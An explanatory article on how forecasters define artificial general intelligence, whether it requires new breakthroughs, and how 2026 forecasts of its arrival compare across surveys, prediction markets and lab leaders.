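# Artificial general intelligence: how forecasters define it, and whether it needs major breakthroughs

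## What is AGI, and what is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match people across the whole range of cognitive work. No agreed test for it exists. Published predictions of its arrival range from the next two or three years to the second half of the century, and a few researchers think it will never come. The predictions differ partly because people use the term for different things, and partly because they disagree about whether the methods behind today's systems will lead to AGI with more computing power and data, or whether new discoveries are needed first.

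Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. The term spread later, from a separate source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with suggesting the term. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term drew a contrast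 with narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects in the same article that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. Goertzel agrees that every real system has limits, but he thinks some are more general than others.

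### How developers make and run a current system

The dispute centres on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of values that training adjusts.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Given "she put the kettle on to make a cup of", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program then adjusts the model's values so that "tea" gets a slightly higher probability next time. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help to lower the loss, so the model learns them. The podcaster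 Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes an experiment that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-generated text, which few people would call a breakthrough.

Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. For example, they give it an algebra problem with a known answer and let it make many attempts. A program checks each result, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can easily check. Patel points out that developers first tuned such "reasoning models" on school mathematics and simple code, and that these models then proved useful in many other fields.

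Computing power also matters after training. Asked for 47 times 86, a model can answer at once, or it can write out 3,760 plus 282 and arrive at 4,042. Writing out the steps takes more computation and is more often right. Researchers call the computation a model uses to answer a question test-time compute. On a hard problem, the model can reason in writing for hours or make many attempts in parallel.

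An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. For example, given a software bug report, it opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass.

As of December 2026, these methods have produced very uneven abilities. AI has proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet AI cannot replace the people in most jobs. Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He considers current models worse than people at almost everything, and says the exceptions are mostly tasks whose results are easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers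 checked, calls such abilities "jagged" and allows that AI may stay jagged instead of becoming generally competent. Two informed people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how close the same system is to AGI, depending on whether they give more weight to the theorems or to the jobs.

### Possible, near, and in need of discoveries

People arguing about AGI tend to conflate three questions: whether it is possible, whether it is near, and whether it needs new discoveries.

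The usual argument that AGI is possible is that brains are physical systems, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the mind is material but still call AGI mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run a model that somebody has been able to construct, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a brain. Working from physics alone would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles.

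They also argue that learning from data does not solve the problem. Machine learning theory guarantees good performance only if new situations come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and they say human life is "non-ergodic", meaning that what happens along one path through time can differ from the average over all possible paths. In an example they borrow from economics, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But over time a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, because the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.949.

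This argument does not show that AGI is impossible. When the distribution changes, the theory no longer guarantees good performance, but performance may still be good. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and they cope, so a changing world does not by itself set them apart from machines. As forecasters define it, AGI also only has to match what people can do, which might not require simulating anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high test scores largely to contamination, meaning that test material leaked into the training data. They have a point about some tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular coding benchmark in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. But leaked answers cannot explain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

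Iris van Rooij and colleagues attempted another impossibility proof in 2024. They argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required would outgrow any realistic supply of computing power. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof allows the data to come from any distribution a computer can sample efficiently, but human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A method that fails on some other distribution may still succeed on human behaviour. Nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable either, as both papers note.

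A predicted date for AGI means little until the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported in October that Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Other forecasters have later events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable change in the economy or in security. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

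According to Sarma and colleagues, the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether AGI needs new discoveries. They divide this into two questions: whether scaling, which means applying more computing power and data to existing methods, will keep improving models, and whether those improvements will be enough to reach general intelligence. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone who expects both. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. They cite the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun as a critic. He argues that models built to predict the next word lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, and that reaching human level will take a different design.

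It is tempting to hear "AGI needs a breakthrough" as "AGI is far away". That step requires a further premise, that breakthroughs come slowly, and several forecasters reject it. LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and he nevertheless expects superintelligence, AI that is better than people at everything, by 2030. His reason is that progress in AI research is itself easy to measure, so AI will become good at it and could then compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year. Hassabis may belong here too: 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. All four combinations of the two answers are open:

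| | AGI is near | AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| No new discovery needed | Amodei: scaling, with AI helping to build its successors | Present methods would suffice, but money, chips or slow adoption hold them back |
| New discovery needed | Patel: AI research by AI supplies what is missing by 2030 | Sceptics who think deep learning has fundamental limits and expect AGI in the 2050s or later |

The top right-hand position has the fewest clear defenders. The closest are the "economic skeptics" whom Sarma and colleagues describe, but many of them doubt only that the economy will change quickly, not that the technology will arrive soon.

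### What a probabilistic forecast is

A careful forecaster estimates, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a curve that never falls. The year in which it passes 50% is the median, and the years in which it passes 25% and 75% are the lower and upper quartiles. Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters, uses a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, the site's curve passed 25% at 2029 and 50% at 2033. This forecast gives a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2029, a 25% chance that it comes between then and 2033, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never. An arrival in 2028 or 2045 would therefore not prove the forecast wrong.

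Surveys build their forecast curves from only a few answers per person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who each gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues undisrupted. Individual researchers' expectations ranged from a few years to hundreds of years.

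A forecaster can also assign some probability to AGI never arriving. If that share is 20%, the curve levels off at 80%. If it is more than half, the forecast has no median, and for Landgrebe and Smith the curve stays at zero. The wording of a question can then change the answer considerably. Suppose a forecaster's curve passes 40% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and levels off at 80%. If asked when AGI will be as likely as not to have arrived, the forecaster answers 2045. If asked for a median date assuming AGI arrives at some point, the same forecaster answers 2035, because 40% is half of 80%.

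Uncertainty about breakthroughs widens the range of dates in a forecast. A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that present methods are enough and produce AGI by 2032. If they are not, AGI requires a discovery, and from 2033 it has a 3% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. The forecast's lower quartile is then before 2032, its median is 2038 and its upper quartile is 2061. Raising the 40% to 55% moves the median to 2032 or earlier, while lowering it to 30% moves the median to about 2043.

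## How do forecasters define AGI?

Forecasters define AGI in very different ways. Some definitions are based on the work a machine could do. Others are based on the tests it would have to pass, how it compares with the human mind, how fast it learns or its effect on the world. A single condition about cost, robots or memory can decide whether a system qualifies.

### The work a machine could do

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition suits forecasters because they can observe paid work. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. If an AI outperformed people at 60% of the tasks in the economy, and those tasks earned 40% of all wages, it would count as AGI by number of tasks but not by share of wages. The charter also doesn't specify whether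 physical work counts or how much the AI may cost to run.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when they expected a much stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone had adopted them. A machine that surpassed people at everything except repairing old plumbing would not meet this definition, nor would one that did all work better than people but cost twice as much.

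An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues give the older one when they discuss a result from the newer survey.

Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast put FAOL almost 70 years later than HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

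Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several explanations. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought FAOL required employers to replace their workers, although the question explicitly said otherwise. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that FAOL requires economic deployment, so respondents may plausibly have made it too.

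The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and proven forecasters, has more precise thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two criteria for a commercially available system:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025.
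- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Under LEAP's definition, if a lawyer costs an employer $100 an hour, an AI may cost up to $500 for the same work, which would be too expensive to count as HLMI. The definition also leaves out robots. Its baseline is 2025, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better with AI's help. The word "every" makes the definition demanding. An AI that met the standard in law, accounting and programming but could do only 80% of a film editor's tasks would not qualify.

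LEAP's panelists estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the same survey describes the system differently, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the very best, but drops the condition about every occupation.

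### Tests it would have to pass

Metaculus has to settle its questions eventually, so it defines AGI by tests with a fairly clear result. Its easier question concerns a "weakly general" AI, which must meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. The standard is that of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
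- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. One puzzle says that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Some copies of the question add that its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
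- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all of this. The clause, reproduced in the notes of the software designer Andy Matuschak, requires the system to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. A bundle of specialised programs would not count. But a single language model trained on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game could qualify, because it could do everything on the list and talk about it, even if it were no better at anything else.

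*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one with an opponent who wants the machine to fail. That now seems wrong. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, though a newer model could presumably meet those three. Specialised programs explored Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but they needed far more than the 100 hours of practice the question allows, so the remaining obstacle is learning the game within that limit.

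Metaculus's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine.
- With suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car.
- It averages at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions from many academic subjects. Some copies of the question also require at least 75% in every subject.
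- On its first attempt, it solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.

Leading models can probably now meet the exam and programming conditions, so the question remains open because of the long interrogation and the model car. Sarma and colleagues expect test-based definitions to produce earlier dates than surveys do, because a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to meet. The car is an exception, since an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot hand would meet LEAP's criteria and fail this question.

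Developers can also prepare for any published test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs work for the AI and does not reveal it in advance. As in the original Turing test, the judge can probe wherever the AI might be weak, but the AI has to do something useful instead of passing for a person. However, the result depends on the judge, which makes such a test harder to use for settling a forecast.

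### Comparison with the human mind

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which replaces the single threshold with a ladder. The levels apply to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the ability to learn new skills:

| Level | How the AI performs |
|---|---|
| Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
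| Competent | At least as well as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals of the time at the first level, "emerging AGI", and thought that no system had reached the second. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person controls fully to an agent that acts by itself, so a very capable system could still have little independence. They left the choice of tasks to later researchers, and without an agreed list, two people can place the same model at different levels.

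Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list. For them, AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built up from decades of test results. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts, one version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that concern the body or the senses, such as smell and touch. They divided what remained into ten domains. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives these scores:

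| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

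As of August 2026, these are still the newest scores on the definition's website, and the coevolution paper was still using the 2025 table in November. Some progress since then could not raise the total. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points in mathematics, so a model that proves famous theorems scores no higher in that category.

Critics object to the plain total because strength in one domain can make up for total failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however high it scores for speed. He adds that rereading long records or searching outside files hides this gap in many models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises uneven scores, built from a family of averages. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but averaging the square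 roots of its ten scores and squaring the result gives 49%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

The criticism is fair for scores below 100. Someone who reads "57%" as "a little over halfway to AGI" assumes that the missing points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones. The criticism does not affect the threshold, since a system with 100 points has no gaps under any average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can qualify a system as AGI by choosing favourable tests. The paper finds it unclear whether an AI qualifies if it performs well only when a person sets it each task. It also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

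Legg distinguishes two thresholds. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI, since he asks for the full range of human abilities. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis does not accept strong scores on narrow tests as proof, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" that would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

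The test is attractive because the system could not have read the answer, provided that nothing later had leaked into its training data. But it checks only one very rare ability. Almost every person would fail it, so a system that failed could still be a minimal AGI. A system could also pass and still be unable to run a shop, so passing would not establish the full range of abilities that Hassabis asks for. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data.

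### How fast it learns

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy any amount of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence ∝ (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

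Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 5,000 practice games and the other after 5 million. They would score the same on a test of chess skill, but the first would be far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. The measure also includes a term for difficulty, so systems score higher for handling situations unlike those they practised on. ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, applies this idea: each puzzle has a new rule that the solver must infer from a few examples.

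A measure of efficiency does not specify the point at which AGI begins, so forecasters must add a threshold before they can predict a date. Chollet has informally suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This threshold suits his theory because people can always invent tasks that a developer did not prepare for. It also makes AGI's arrival hard to confirm, since failing to find a qualifying task does not prove that none exists.

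Many arguments about other definitions are also about whether to test existing skills or the ability to learn new ones. Current models contain more knowledge than any one person has, but an ordinary adult can become useful in an unfamiliar job within months. The model therefore has the advantage on a test of existing skills, but may lose it if the test allows time to learn.

### Its effect on the world

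Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An increase from 3% to 30% a year, for example, would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

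Growth is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on much besides AI. A machine could surpass people at every task and still not be transformative in this sense if governments restricted it or there were too few chips to run it. Conversely, an AI that automated only research might transform the economy without being able to do most jobs. Forecasters nevertheless often quote dates for transformative AI as dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this with an influential 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and corrects this in a footnote.

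The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says it has basically abandoned the term AGI in favour of a series of narrower milestones. The first is the automated coder, which exists, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model defines it more exactly, as an AI that would let the company progress as fast with no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

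The later milestones are:

- **Superhuman AI researcher.** As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice as large as that person's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI is nine above it.
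- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means that with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best people is twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

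When the group does use "AGI" in its forecast tables, it means TED-AI. An automated coder is a much smaller achievement, since it could be useless at law or medicine. The group singles it out because automated programming might speed up AI research. But the early milestones depend on a choice that no company has to make, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when one has been reached. There is also no obvious measurement to use instead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had been relying on the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They concede that they do not know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough.

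Cotra has since proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population", which requires AI systems, robots, chip factories and power plants that could keep running and multiplying if all humans suddenly died. In an early 2026 essay, she writes that phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" lose people's attention and mean different things to different readers, whereas people who disagree about the future will openly disagree about this milestone. Reaching it depends on companies installing enough robots as well as on what AI can do. Cotra considers that an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own production as soon as they can. However, her definition would exclude a system that surpassed people at all intellectual work but still needed human electricians.

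### One model, six definitions

Consider a typical frontier model of late 2026, with the uneven abilities described earlier: strong at theorems and software, but unable to take over most jobs. It also does well on written exams in nearly every academic subject, and it retains little from the work it does unless it keeps notes. Whether this model is AGI depends on the definition:

| Definition | Conditions it meets | Conditions it fails | What is unclear |
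|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Matches an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks | None | Little |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and probably the Turing test | None for certain | Whether it can learn the Atari game within 100 hours |
| Automated coder | Does long programming tasks by itself | None for certain | Whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI |
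| OpenAI's charter | Works autonomously for long periods, at least on software | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | How to count "most" |
| LEAP | Is commercially available | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Whether long tasks stay within five times the human cost |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing | Full marks in all ten domains | How far its memory has improved since GPT-5 |

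The model meets one definition, may meet two more and fails three. It also fails HLMI, which requires every task LEAP does, plus physical ones. The theorems barely help it meet these definitions, because mathematics is one of ten domains for Hendrycks and colleagues and a tiny part of the economy for OpenAI, and LEAP treats mathematicians as one occupation among hundreds. Someone who thinks AGI is mainly about discovery, as the Einstein Test suggests, would be much more impressed by the model.

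### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people say AGI has already arrived. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time, despite their flaws, already had the most important parts of AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball later claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

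Cotra disagreed. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought better prompts or tools would not have fixed this, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and using long-term memory flexibly. That is why they could beat experts on single tasks and still fail at long, open-ended projects. Failing to run one business does not disprove a claim about "most" work, but the weakness Cotra identifies affects a great many jobs. Although models have improved considerably since then, they still cannot replace the people in most occupations, so Ball's claim about OpenAI's definition looks premature even in December 2026.

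Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, including the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks, argue more broadly that current language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the university. Johnson connects their argument with an experiment at the same university. In each round, a judge talked to a person and a machine for about five minutes and then had to say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. This result shows great skill at conversation, but it is little evidence of whether the model could finish a month's work.

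The scholars argue more convincingly that general intelligence doesn't require unlimited breadth, since people have it and no individual can do every job or answer questions in every field. If the standard is one ordinary person's range of knowledge and skills, current models exceed it in many respects, but they fall short if it includes learning a new job from experience. LEAP and HLMI set a third standard, the combined abilities of all human workers, which no person could meet. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI is here comes from people switching between these three standards.

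### Is the concept too vague to be useful?

Some researchers would rather not use the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it creates an illusion of consensus, since people who want very different things can all say they are working towards AGI. They also think a vague goal encourages bad science, because nobody can say what would count as failure, and disguises decisions about values as technical ones. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

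Their argument is mainly about what researchers should aim for, and a poor goal can still be worth forecasting. But vague definitions cause trouble in forecasting too. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 where participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. They also warn that AI could become dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks or biology before it is AGI by any definition. For that reason, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities rather than for general intelligence.

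Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the concept of AGI by arguing that a vaguely defined goal can still be clearly distant or clearly close. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, for example, but a driver in Copenhagen knows they are far away. The surveys partly support Irving. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved earlier for both HLMI and FAOL, so AGI seemed closer than before under either definition. But the forecasts moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL, and the two dates remained decades apart.

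Irving's defence works best when all the definitions are far off, as they were for the chatbots of 2015, or when a system has met them all. The models of late 2026 are in between, so it matters in practice which definition a forecaster is using. A company deciding how many programmers to train needs to know about the automated coder. LEAP's criteria are more useful to a government planning for unemployment among office workers. Cotra's self-sufficient population may matter more than either to a government worried about losing control of AI.

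## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how much depends on the definition?

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the late 2050s. The earliest dates come from leaders of AI companies and from people who expect AI to automate AI research, and the latest come from a broad panel of experts. The dates are hard to compare directly because some forecasters are predicting a much more demanding milestone than others.

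Two of DeepMind's founders expect AGI within about three years. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, and that by October he had shortened this to two to three years, though other outlets give different figures for the start of the year.

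In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. They disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. The other forecasts below come from groups. On Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered the question about weakly general AI and about 1,900 the harder one.

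| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | By October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: four tests, no robotics | Median September 2027; middle half of the forecast from September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI: as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
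| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Over 50% within about three years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | By October 2026 | "General" AI: four harder tests, including robotics | Median November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
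| Erdil | November 2026 | Same explosion as Kokotajlo | 10–20% within about three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

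People keep citing old dates long after the forecasters have dropped them. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast to 2034. That date was for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI as December 2030.

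Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved almost three years later and then all the way back, within 20 months. His median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August and December 2030 by the following January. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than it expected. By late November Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. According to the November update by Lifland and colleagues, the main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

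Metaculus forecasters have also changed their estimates. In 2020, their median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away. According to 80,000 Hours, the median was 2033 by February 2026, two years later than it had been a year earlier. It then moved forward to November 2030.

### How the question changes the answer

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is from October 2023, so its forecasts are dated, but it shows how much wording can matter. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, by 2116.

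The two curves start fairly close together but diverge at higher probabilities. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the published method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, and FAOL in 2843. The 2843 date mostly reflects a large minority of respondents who gave full automation very little chance on any ordinary timescale.

The form of the question matters even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a stated number of years. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers include these medians:

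| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a stated period |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked to name a date typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2043, while those asked to name a probability typically gave it an even chance by 2063. The answers differ by 20 years even though both groups were considering the same kind of machine. The published figure of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

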